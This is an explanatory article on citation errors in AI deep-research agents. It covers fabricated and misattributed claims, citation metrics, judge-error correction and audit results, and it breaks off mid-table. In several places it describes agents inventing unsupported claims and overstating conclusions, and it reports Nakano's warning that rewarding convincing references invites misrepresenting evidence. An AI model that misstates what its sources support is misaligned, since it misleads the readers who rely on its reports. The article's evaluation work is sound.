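# Unsupported claims and citation errors in web-browsing research agents, and what cross-verification does about them

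## How a research agent writes a report, and what counts as an error

A research agent is software built on a large language model that takes a question, searches the web over many steps, reads pages and writes a report with citations. Companies mostly sell these agents as "deep research". A single report can contain hundreds of factual claims. Some claims are not supported by the pages they cite, some citations lead to pages that never existed, and some cited pages support the claim but are wrong. Understanding why these failures need different remedies requires knowing how the agent produces a report.

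A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, and a reader can't look up where an answer came from. To address this, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages, trained a retriever to select the few most relevant to a question, and gave those passages to the model along with the question. The technique, now usually shortened to RAG, searched a fixed collection. A year later, OpenAI connected a model to the live web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser and to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", citing references in its answers.

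The commercial products came three years later. Google opened its Deep Research feature to paying Gemini users on 11 December 2024, and Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, promised that it would do hours of research in minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), published on 2 February, announced an agent that works on a question for 5 to 30 minutes and draws on hundreds of online sources.

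### From question to report

WebGPT is old, but the loop is still easiest to see there because it has so few parts. At each step, the model received a short written summary (the question, the text of the open page, and a few other details). It carried nothing else over from earlier steps, so it lost whatever the summary left out. It responded with one command from a fixed list, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage. It took notes by quoting passages, which the browser stored with the page's title and domain. Once browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored quotations, without access to the pages themselves.

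Current agents follow the same process in a more elaborate form. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, divides the work into planning, web exploration and report generation. The agent first breaks the question into smaller ones, and Google's product shows this plan to the user for approval before starting. The agent then alternates between searching and reading, using each finding to choose the next query. In *AgentScope 1.0* (2025), a toolkit for developers, the research agent reads broadly across many queries before extracting the full content of a few promising pages. It adds useful results to a rough draft as it goes, then produces the final report from that draft.

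Some agents record citations with their notes, and others add them after the report is written. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the second approach, in which a separate "CitationAgent" receives the finished report and the documents and works out where citations belong. Anthropic writes that this step ensures proper attribution for every claim, which describes the step's purpose rather than a measured result. If the writing agent has produced a sentence that no document supports, the citation step can only leave it uncited or attach the closest available page.

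Most of the larger systems split the job among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found the same three roles in the leading open-source systems. A searcher compresses retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. The names and the exact division vary. For example, *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) has parallel readers, an aggregator that merges their extracts into "mini-reports", and a separate writer. Its orchestrator tracks what is still missing and decides when to stop searching.

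Research systems split the work among agents mostly because a model can hold only so much text at once, in what is called its context window. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its subagents each read in their own context window and return condensed findings. A lead agent may therefore write confidently about a page it has never seen, using notes on a summary of that page. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can degrade as they are passed along.

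### Existence, support and truth

Readers tend to take a citation as a sign that the sentence is reliable. That judgment involves three separate questions: whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

A reader can usually check whether a cited page exists by opening its address, although the page may have disappeared since the agent read it. To check whether the page supports a sentence, the reader compares the sentence with the page's text and doesn't need to know whether the page is right. Checking whether the sentence is true requires evidence from outside the page.

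A page can support a false claim. Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT a trick question about whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, and the model replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They chose this example to show that when the model quotes an unreliable source, its answer can match the source and still be nonsense. Most errors are harder to spot. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point to cited sources that are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A reference list doesn't show whether later work has overturned a paper.

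A system can also answer correctly when its sources don't contain the answer. Lewis and colleagues looked at the questions in one standard test set for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, and their system still got 11.8% of them right. Hints in the passages may have helped with some, but the model was presumably drawing on its training for many of the others. If a report cited one of those passages for such an answer, the sentence would be true but the source would not support it. This is still a defect, because a reader who checked the source could not tell whether the model had remembered the answer or invented it.

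Some claims have no citation at all. Huang and colleagues note that these are often claims an agent has synthesized from several documents, so checking only the citations can miss the sentences that state the report's conclusions.

Citations became the usual evidence of a report's reliability largely because checking whether a source supports a claim is much quicker than checking whether the claim is true. Checking the truth of one claim in a technical report can take an expert hours, according to Huang and colleagues. Nakano and colleagues made WebGPT collect references so that the people comparing thousands of answers for accuracy wouldn't have to research every question themselves. Different judges also agree more often about support than about truth, because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support.

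The companies then offered customers the same convenience. OpenAI advertised "clear citations" that make the information easy to verify, and Google offered links to the original sources. Evaluators also relied on citations, and sometimes blurred the distinction between a supported claim and a true one. Anthropic's grading rubric, for example, has a criterion named "factual accuracy" that tests whether the claims match the sources. The rubric scores source quality separately, which helps, but a report could do well on all of these criteria while repeating a mistake from a good source.

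Nakano and colleagues warned early on that citations make an answer look more authoritative, when people already tend to rely too heavily on automated systems. They also warned that a model rewarded in training for references that human judges find convincing has an incentive to pick such references even where they misrepresent the overall evidence.

OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement that the agent sometimes hallucinated facts and could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumors. Since February 2026, OpenAI has let users restrict searches to sites they trust, which should help with rumors but does not stop the agent from misreporting a trusted page. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes a later agent trained specifically to reduce hallucinations, but an agent that never invents anything can still repeat a rumor and cite its source accurately.

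### Fabrication and misattribution

An unsupported claim is one that its cited sources do not back. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, divide unsupported claims into misattributions and fabrications. They first compare a claim in the report with the documents it cites. If those documents do not support it, they compare it with everything the agent retrieved. The claim is a misattribution if another retrieved page supports it, and a fabrication if none does.

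Hirsch and colleagues give real cases of misattribution and fabrication. One agent wrote that PwC's American firm was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited the company's press release. The release gives the $1 billion figure but not the percentage, which the agent took from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article without citing either. The percentage is therefore a misattribution. Another agent fabricated a procedure for "scheduled autoscaling" on GKE, a Google cloud service, including command-line options, and cited real Google documentation that does not contain those options.

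A correct fact that the model remembered from training counts as a fabrication if no retrieved page contains it. The term does not imply that the claim is false or that the agent intended to deceive. Identifying a fabrication also requires a full record of what the agent retrieved. For commercial agents, Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct that record from what the products' web pages displayed. If the display left out a page the agent had read, a misattribution could be misclassified as a fabrication.

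As an invented example, suppose a report contains the sentence "The Norvik ferry carried 412,000 passengers in 2024", with a link to a page on the ferry operator's website. Here are four ways this could go wrong.

| What a checker finds | Does the page exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link gives an error, and no web archive has a copy of the page | Probably never did | No | Unknown | Hallucinated URL |
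| The page covers the Norvik route, with a timetable and news of a new vessel, but has no passenger count. Nor does any other page the agent retrieved | Yes | No | Unknown | Fabrication |
| The page has no passenger count, but a county transport report that the agent also retrieved gives 412,000 | Yes | No | Yes, if the county report is right | Misattribution |
| The page gives 412,000, but the ticket records show 214,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Faithful citation of a wrong source |

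The dead link is the easiest error to catch, since a reader or a simple program only has to try it. But a reader can learn little about the number from a dead link, because the agent may have read 412,000 in the county report and then garbled the address, or it may have had no source at all.

The second and third cases look identical to someone who has only the finished report. In both, the link opens a real page about the right ferry, and only a careful reading shows that the figure is missing. Someone who also has the agent's retrieval record can tell the cases apart. If the record includes the county report, changing the link fixes the error. Otherwise, someone has to search again for a source or delete the sentence.

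In the fourth case, comparing the sentence with the page can't reveal the error, because the two agree. The checker needs the ticket records or another count of the passengers. Another website that gives the same 412,000 would be very weak evidence if its author had copied the number from the operator's page.

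## Measuring whether a citation supports its claim

Comparing how well several research agents cite their sources can take tens of thousands of checks, so researchers give most of the reading to a model judge. This is a language model that receives a statement and the text of a page and returns a verdict on whether the page supports the statement.

Evaluations all follow much the same steps. Evaluators split the report into statements, decide which ones need a citation, match citations to statements, fetch the cited pages and have the judge decide whether the pages support the statements. Each step involves seemingly minor choices, and a single one can change a score by 30 percentage points.

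### Citation recall and precision

Most evaluations report one or both of these numbers:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their cited sources fully support}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A hypothetical report has 10 statements that need a citation. Eight have at least one, and the cited sources fully support six of them. The report contains 12 citations, of which 7 support their statement. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 7/12, or 58%.

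Some evaluators leave uncited statements out of the denominator, which raises the first figure to 6/8, or 75%. *ResearcherBench* (2025) reports both "faithfulness", which covers only claims that have a citation, and "groundedness", which covers all factual claims. Faithfulness alone can overrate an agent that rarely cites anything, because a report with 100 factual claims and a single, accurate citation would score 100%.

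Precision gets complicated when a statement cites several pages. Suppose a report says that a ferry carried 12% more passengers in 2024 than in 2023, and cites one page for each year's count. Neither page supports the sentence alone, but together they do. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing illustrated reports, handles this with a definition used in several earlier papers. Let $f(c,R)=1$ if the sources $R$, read together, support claim $c$, and 0 otherwise. A citation $r$ counts toward precision if

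$$f(c,R)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \big[\,f(c,\{r\})=1 \ \text{ or } \ f(c,R\setminus\{r\})=0\,\big].$$

In words, a citation counts if the sources together support the claim and the citation is either enough by itself or necessary for the others to support the claim. Both ferry pages count, but a timetable cited alongside them would not. Oddly, if the report cited two pages that both gave the 2023 figure, neither would count, because the sentence would still be supported if either one were removed.

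Many evaluators avoid this by checking each citation alone, which can change the score considerably. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) introduces a research agent whose citation accuracy was 56% to 61%, depending on the version, when the judge saw one citation at a time. When the developers drew 20 cases at random and showed the judge all of a claim's citations together, accuracy was about 90%. The sample is small, and the developers had a motive to explain their low score. A judge with more text also has more chances to find support, and the pooled figure hides any citations that contribute nothing. Still, the gap is large enough that nobody should compare a per-citation score with a pooled one.

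### Splitting the report into statements

Huang and colleagues check whole sentences, copied word for word, and if any part of a sentence fails, the whole sentence fails. They chose this over splitting sentences into atomic claims, which state one fact each, because automatic splitting introduces its own errors.

Suppose one of the failing sentences in the invented report contains three facts, and the cited page supports two. Splitting that sentence into three turns 10 statements into 12, with 8 fully supported. Recall rises from 60% to 67%, although the report's claims haven't changed. Long sentences are the most likely to fail under the whole-sentence rule. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of support, a sentence with three facts has a 73% chance of full support, and one with five has a 59% chance. An agent that writes dense prose will therefore look less reliable than one that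 makes the same claims in short sentences.

Evaluators also have to decide which statements need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, leaves this to the judge. An uncited factual statement gets a recall score of 0, while an uncited transition, summary or reasoning step gets 1. Filler can therefore raise the average. Adding five transitional sentences to the invented report would bring its average to 11/15, or 73%. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), which describes a report-writing competition, instead excludes neutral labels from both the numerator and the denominator of its main measure. Under that rule, the five sentences would leave recall at 60%.

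Exempting summaries is also risky, because an uncited sentence that the judge waves through as a "summary" may be the report's main conclusion.

### Matching citations to statements

Agents often write three or four sentences and put a single citation at the end. It isn't obvious whether the citation covers all of them or only the last.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, treat a citation as covering all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage, since language models commonly cite this way. They apply the rule with a parser, a program that reads the report's formatting, instead of asking a language model to pair statements with links. The parser has the advantage of always producing the same pairs from the same report, but it can't determine whether the agent meant a citation to cover all of those sentences.

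In the invented report, suppose the two uncited statements come directly before a cited one. The rule gives each of them that citation, so there are now 14 statement–citation pairs to check. If the page contains both facts, recall rises to 8/10 and precision to 9/14, or 64%. If it contains neither, the two missing citations now count as wrong ones, so recall stays at 6/10 and precision falls to 7/14, or 50%.

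*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) scores missing and wrong citations separately. One score drops for every factual claim without a proper citation. A separate count records dead links, links to irrelevant pages and pages that don't support the claim. If a claim cites five sources and none supports it, the count rises by five, so reports that cite many sources per claim can accumulate errors quickly.

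### Fetching the pages

The judge can only assess text that the evaluators can retrieve, and websites often block automated tools. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and research agents, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the cited pages. Some were behind paywalls and others were gone. They excluded these pages from every calculation that needed the full text, reasoning that users probably couldn't open them either. Onweller and colleagues instead count paywalled pages, missing pages and timeouts as failed links.

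If two of the five failing citations in the invented report lead to paywalled pages, precision is 7/12 (58%) when they count as failures and 7/10 (70%) when they are excluded. Neither treatment is clearly right, because the agent may have read pages that the evaluators can't open, or it may have seen only a search snippet. Excluding paywalled pages also skews the sample, since newspapers and academic publishers use paywalls more than blogs do.

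Long pages cause a different problem, because the judge may see only the opening. To save money, Wang and colleagues first have the judge look at a page's title or first few hundred tokens, and stop there if the topic seems wrong. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, typically less than a thousand words, when checking relevance. The opening of a news article usually shows what it is about, but the opening of a 300-page annual report may not mention the subsidiary that the claim concerns, so the judge could wrongly reject the citation.

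*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark that mostly avoids fetching sources, because the agents supply excerpts from them with the report. This works around paywalls, but the score depends on the agents quoting their sources accurately. When only a source's title is available, the judge can award half credit, although a title that suggests the right subject rarely confirms a specific figure.

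### Judging support

The judge has to decide what counts as support when comparing the statement with the page. The hard cases are mostly those with partial support, where the page confirms the number but not the year, or describes a trend that the report presents as a cause.

Onweller and colleagues give each fact a yes or no, with no covering facts that are contradicted, absent or uncertain. In the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied, partial support counts toward precision but not recall. If one of the five failing citations in the invented report partly supports its statement, precision rises to 8/12 (67%) and recall stays at 60%.

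*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1, and reports both the average score and the share of fully supported claims. If a report makes eight claims with one source each, and six are fully supported, the average is 0.75 when the other two have partial support and 0.5 when they have none. The share with full support is 75% in both cases, so a reader who sees only that figure can't tell a report with loose wording from one with invented facts.

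*CompareDR* (2026) makes the finest distinctions, instructing its judge to choose among five verdicts: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. A yes-or-no verdict would not distinguish a page that gives no passenger count for the ferry, which leaves the report's figure open, from a page that gives a different count, which suggests the figure is wrong. A page that failed to load does not count as a contradiction. The judge may combine several cited sources but may not fill in a missing step in the argument. It rules separately on whether the claim is true. Other sources can help establish that, but they can't change the verdict on the citation.

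### DeepTRACE's two matrices

Most evaluators check a statement only against the sources it cites. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues checked every statement against every source the answer listed, which took about 80,000 judgments for 2,727 answers. They collected the answers through the products' public websites because the developer interfaces didn't provide everything they needed.

The results go into two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix, a tick means that the statement cites the source. In the factual-support matrix, a tick means that the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. The published example has seven statements, six of them relevant to the question, and five sources. The citation matrix has 7 ticks and the support matrix has 10. Four of the 7 citations are to a source that supports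 the statement, so they have ticks in both matrices.

| Measure | How to read it off the matrices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | Ticks in both matrices, divided by ticks in the citation matrix | 4/7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Ticks in both matrices, divided by ticks in the support matrix | 4/10 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements with an empty row in the support matrix, divided by all relevant statements | 1/6 |
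| Uncited sources | Sources with an empty column in the citation matrix, divided by all listed sources | 0/5 |
| Source necessity | Sources needed to cover every supported statement, divided by all listed sources | 3/5 |

Three more measures concern the answer's text: whether it presents only one side of a debate, whether it does so with great confidence, and how many of its statements address the question.

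Citation accuracy is precision with each citation checked alone. The unsupported-statement rate is more unusual because it counts a statement only if no source in the list supports it. In the example, the sixth statement cites a source that doesn't support it, but another listed source does, so the citation counts as inaccurate but the statement doesn't count as unsupported. The third statement cites two sources, but nothing in the list supports it, so it counts as unsupported.

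This is close to the distinction between misattribution and fabrication, except that the matrices cover only the sources the answer lists, not everything the agent retrieved. The published rates are also hard to compare with recall, because an answer can have no unsupported statements and still cite the wrong source every time.

A low thoroughness score isn't necessarily a fault. If five listed sources all confirm a date and the answer cites only one, it scores one out of five for that date, though most readers would be satisfied with one good citation. An agent that lists many overlapping sources therefore tends to score lower.

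Source necessity is meant to identify redundant sources, but as the paper describes it, the metric can miss them. The algorithm the paper names computes a minimum vertex cover, not the smallest set of sources that covers every statement. If three sources each support the same three statements, one source would be enough, but the minimum vertex cover has three members, so none of the sources would look redundant.

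### How DeepResearch Bench scores citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Its citation scoring is simpler than DeepTRACE's, and later papers, including *A Tale of Two Graphs*, have reused it.

A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement from the report and the URL it cites. If several statements cite the same page for the same fact, the judge keeps only one, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a well-sourced figure. A separate tool then fetches the text of each page, and the judge marks each pair of statement and page "support" or "not support".

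A report's citation accuracy is $N_s/N_u$, where $N_u$ is the number of pairs in the report and $N_s$ is the number marked "support". A report with no citations gets 0. The benchmark's overall figure is the average across all tasks. Du and colleagues also report "effective citations", the average number of supported pairs per task. The invented report would have an accuracy of 58% and 7 effective citations if none of its pairs were duplicates.

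Accuracy here is a form of precision, and the benchmark has no matching recall figure. The two uncited statements in the invented report therefore wouldn't affect its score, and an agent can score very well by citing only its safest claims.

Averaging accuracy by task also affects the score, because each report counts equally regardless of how many citations it has. Suppose an agent writes one report with 2 citations, both of which support their claims, and another with 100 citations, of which 50 do. Its average accuracy is 75%, but only 52 of its 102 citations (51%) support their claims.

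The count of effective citations partly offsets this, since an agent with few citations can't score well on it. However, *A Tale of Two Graphs* points out that an agent can raise its count without telling the reader anything new by keeping duplicate or low-quality pages, which some agents deliberately discard. The benchmark's second version dropped both citation scores and instead measures whether a report finds the relevant facts.

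### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All of these scores depend on the judge being right. *A Tale of Two Graphs* rescored the commercial agents' reports from DeepResearch Bench with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Perplexity's citation accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. Grok's fell from 84% to 68%, which moved it from second to last among the four commercial agents that Du and colleagues had compared. Some cited pages may have changed or disappeared between the two runs, so the new judge may not explain the whole difference.

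Model judges agree with people more often when the question is narrow. When Wang and colleagues asked leading models for a single rating from 0 to 10, the models agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Agreement was 86% when the models had to find individual claims without proper citations. With the single rating, the models tended to stop checking for errors after judging the whole text favorably.

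Even a fairly good judge can distort an error rate badly. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and $p$ its specificity, the share of supported claims that it passes. If the true unsupported rate is $t$, the judge will flag

$$\text{observed rate} = s\,t + (1-p)(1-t).$$

The first term is the errors it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $t$ gives

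$$t = \frac{\text{observed rate} + p - 1}{s + p - 1}.$$

If the judge flags 30% of claims, with $s = 0.90$ and $p = 0.85$, the true unsupported rate is $(0.30 + 0.85 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 - 1) = 0.15/0.75$, or 20%. In a sample of 1,000 claims, 200 would be unsupported, and the judge would flag 180 of them. It would also wrongly flag 120 of the 800 supported claims, so 40% of its 300 flags would be false alarms. This judge would flag 15% of the claims even in a report where every claim was supported.

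Rogan and Gladen published the formula in epidemiology in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model judges, estimates $s$ and $p$ from a sample of human-labeled cases, and gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator and analyzes its statistical behavior.

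The correction's denominator is $J = s + p - 1$. A judge that passes every claim has $s = 0$ and $p = 1$, so $J$ is zero and no correction is possible. That judge would still agree with people 80% of the time if 80% of the claims were supported, so a single agreement rate is a poor measure of how well a judge works. As $J$ shrinks, the variance of the corrected estimate grows as $1/J^2$. The correction multiplies the variance by about 1.8 at $J = 0.75$ and by about 11 at $J = 0.3$.

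*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once and then apply them to every model they test. But a judge may do worse on an agent that paraphrases heavily than on one that stays close to its sources. If the specificity for a new agent were 0.80 instead of 0.85, an observed rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 14%, not 20%. The same kind of mismatch distorts the estimate far more when the judge is weak.

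Du and colleagues report the agreement rates needed for the correction. On 100 randomly sampled pairs, their judge agreed with people on 96% of the pairs that people had marked "support" and 92% of those marked "not support". If the human labels are correct, an observed unsupported rate of 22% becomes about 20%. But 100 pairs are too few to estimate the agreement rates precisely. If only 25 of them were marked "not support", one more mistake on those pairs would have lowered the 92% to 88%.

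Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also compared their judge with human labels on 100 checks and report a correlation of 0.62. A reader can't use that figure in the formula because it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. It also isn't especially reassuring, because the judge in the worked example would have a correlation of about 0.65 with the correct labels even though it inflated a true rate of 20% to 30%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say they treat their results as descriptive and do not take the judge's output as ground truth.

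### How far to trust human labels

The correction needs human labels, and good ones are hard to collect. Benchmark developers often ask people which of two reports they prefer, then check that the automatic scores produce a similar ranking. Hwang and colleagues tested this approach with five hired experts and found that the experts' agreement on their preferences was only 55%. They concluded that overall preferences are useful for ranking systems, but that validating a particular measure, such as citation precision, requires human labels for that specific measure.

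Direct labels can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check research reports in their own fields. Each specialist proposed six research questions on topics where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. They checked 40 claims per report, picked for importance and risk of error. About a quarter of all the claims they labeled were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

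They got 60.8% of the test claims right.

That result comes from a test set in which 120 of the 143 claims were planted errors, so someone who marked every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The researchers had aimed for four unsupported claims to every supported one. They made the unsupported claims by altering real sentences from reports to imitate mistakes that models make, such as reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attaching the wrong citation.

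The specialists were evidently accepting many false claims. Their score works out to 87 correct answers. If they recognized all 23 genuine claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. They caught at most 73%, and only if they got every genuine claim wrong.

Ordinary reports contain fewer errors. Without the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. A specialist who caught 53% of errors and never rejected a good claim would judge about 87% of those claims correctly. The 60.8% therefore mainly reflects the errors that experts miss and should not be read as their accuracy on a typical report.

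Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' job from labeling to auditing, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. The experts' first labels, with written reasons, serve as the starting benchmark. An agent checks the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with the benchmark, it must submit its own verdict and evidence. An expert compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the agent's is stronger. The researchers then score the agent against the revised labels.

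After the unassisted round, the experts went through three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger agent. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The unassisted round took about two-thirds of the experts' total time. Later rounds took much less time because there were fewer disputes to settle.

In the first audit, the improvement came from experts correcting 32 wrong answers after seeing a correct verdict from the agent. When the agent was wrong, they kept 19 correct answers and it misled them on 4. The agent alone would have scored 73%, so the experts and agent together did better than either alone. This is fairly good evidence that people can judge an argument about a claim more reliably than they can research the claim from scratch. However, the rise to 90.9% also reflects better agents, and the study had no comparison group of experts who took a second look without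 help.

The expert and the agent were both wrong on another 16 test claims, and the audit fixed none of them. The auditor only sees claims on which the two disagree, so a false claim that both accept is not audited. Stronger agents in later rounds can reopen some of these cases, but only if they don't make the same mistake.

The specialists were judging whether claims held up against the scientific literature, which is harder than judging whether one page supports one sentence. Labels for citation support are probably better than 60.8%, but there is no comparable test with planted errors to show by how much. If human labelers accept bad citations that a model judge correctly flags, the evaluators will record those flags as false alarms. They will then underestimate the judge's specificity, and the formula will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

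## Error rates found in finished reports

Published audits put the share of unsupported statements in an agent's answers at 12.5% to 97.5%. Some of this spread comes from real differences between agents, but much of it comes from how the auditors counted, and a few of the figures look like mistakes. The audits agree more on the typical error, in which the link works and the page is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim.

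### Working links, unsupported claims

Early tests found cruder errors. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gave eight AI search engines excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and link to it. The engines got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained made-up or broken links. These results are mostly of historical interest because they date from March 2025 and cover quick search tools whose makers have since replaced the models.

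In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at PwC published a test of 14 newer models on longer tasks. They ran every model in the same kind of research agent, on questions from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online. For each claim-citation pair, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Here are the results for nine of the models.

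| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
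| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5. The three open-source models produced a cited report for at most 40% of the questions.

The small gaps between models may be noise. The paper gives the number of questions as 130, but each model probably answered only 30. The published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are all multiples of 1/30, and several of them are impossible with 130 questions. If each model did answer 30, the figures for Pixtral Large, the weakest open-source model, come from five reports.

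The low scores themselves are harder to attribute to judge error. If the judge caught 90% of unsupported claims and passed 85% of supported ones, as in the earlier worked example, GPT-5.4's corrected failure rate would be about 50%, down from 52%. A judge would have to be far less accurate than that, or apply a much stricter standard than a human reader would, to make a reliable agent appear to fail half the time.

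LiveResearchBench shows the same pattern in systems from 2025. Wang and colleagues counted three kinds of error in market analyses, averaged per report:

| System | Dead links | Irrelevant pages | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 |
| Open Deep Research (running on GPT-5) | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 |

On a second task, which involved collecting information widely, the same systems made 19 to 47 errors per report, again mostly unsupported claims. These counts are large, but they aren't rates, because they don't account for how many citations a report contains. Sixty errors would be much worse in a report with 80 citations than in one with 600.

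### Differences between agents

DeepTRACE compared finished products instead of models running in the same agent. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues entered 303 questions on the products' public websites. They reported results as of 27 August 2025, using GPT-5 as the judge. Specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed 135 questions. The other 168 were debate questions, some leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

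| Product and mode | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com ARI (research agent) | 62.9% | 39.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
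| Bing Copilot search | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| You.com search | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity search | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 47.0% | 39.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 40% to 80% for the citation accuracy of deep research agents. ARI's accuracy is just below that range, and that of GPT-5 web search, which is in the same results table, is further below it. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text.

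Perplexity, You.com and Copilot have much higher unsupported-statement rates in deep research than in ordinary search, but there are good reasons to doubt that deep research makes them that much worse. The rate covers only statements that the judge considered relevant to the question, and some products had very few. Gemini's answers averaged 24 statements, of which the judge considered 12% relevant, so its unsupported-statement rate of 53.6% is based on about three statements per answer. The rate for GPT-5 deep research is based on about 124.

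Perplexity's figure, 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported, is even odder. Its deep research answers averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, or three or four per answer. If so few of the roughly seven relevant statements in each answer had support, nearly all of the accurate citations must have been attached to statements the judge classified as irrelevant. The paper describes those as typically openings and closings without factual content, where an agent would be unlikely to put most of its accurate citations.

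The share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100% for three of the systems, including GPT-5 deep research (87.5% and 12.5%). Two separately measured quantities would rarely do that even once, so the table may contain an error. Citation accuracy is probably more reliable because it doesn't depend on the relevance filter. GPT-5 deep research has the highest citation accuracy, but it made almost 200 citations per answer and one in five failed, which is about 40 bad citations per answer.

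OpenAI also came first in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, a December 2025 paper from a team at the phone maker OPPO. Its benchmark, FINDER, uses the 100 tasks and the citation measures of DeepResearch Bench, but seven specialists rewrote the prompts to be more demanding by specifying things like length, scope and format. Citation accuracy was 66% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 5% for Perplexity. The open-source systems with published results scored between 9% and 42%.

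### Newer models

The latest figures on the share of unsupported citations seem to be those from Onweller and colleagues, which cover models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Audits from October and November 2026 cover newer models but measure other things.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined only a report's main conclusions, usually six or seven. For each one, one model searched all the documents cited in the report for supporting evidence, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). For example, one report described a family of image models as less prone to overfitting (memorizing their training data). The evidence showed they can be more prone to it when data are scarce, and the judge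 gave the claim a 4.

These are the results on ResearcherBench, whose questions are about AI research:

| System | Overstated conclusions (score 3–5) | Severely overstated (4–5) |
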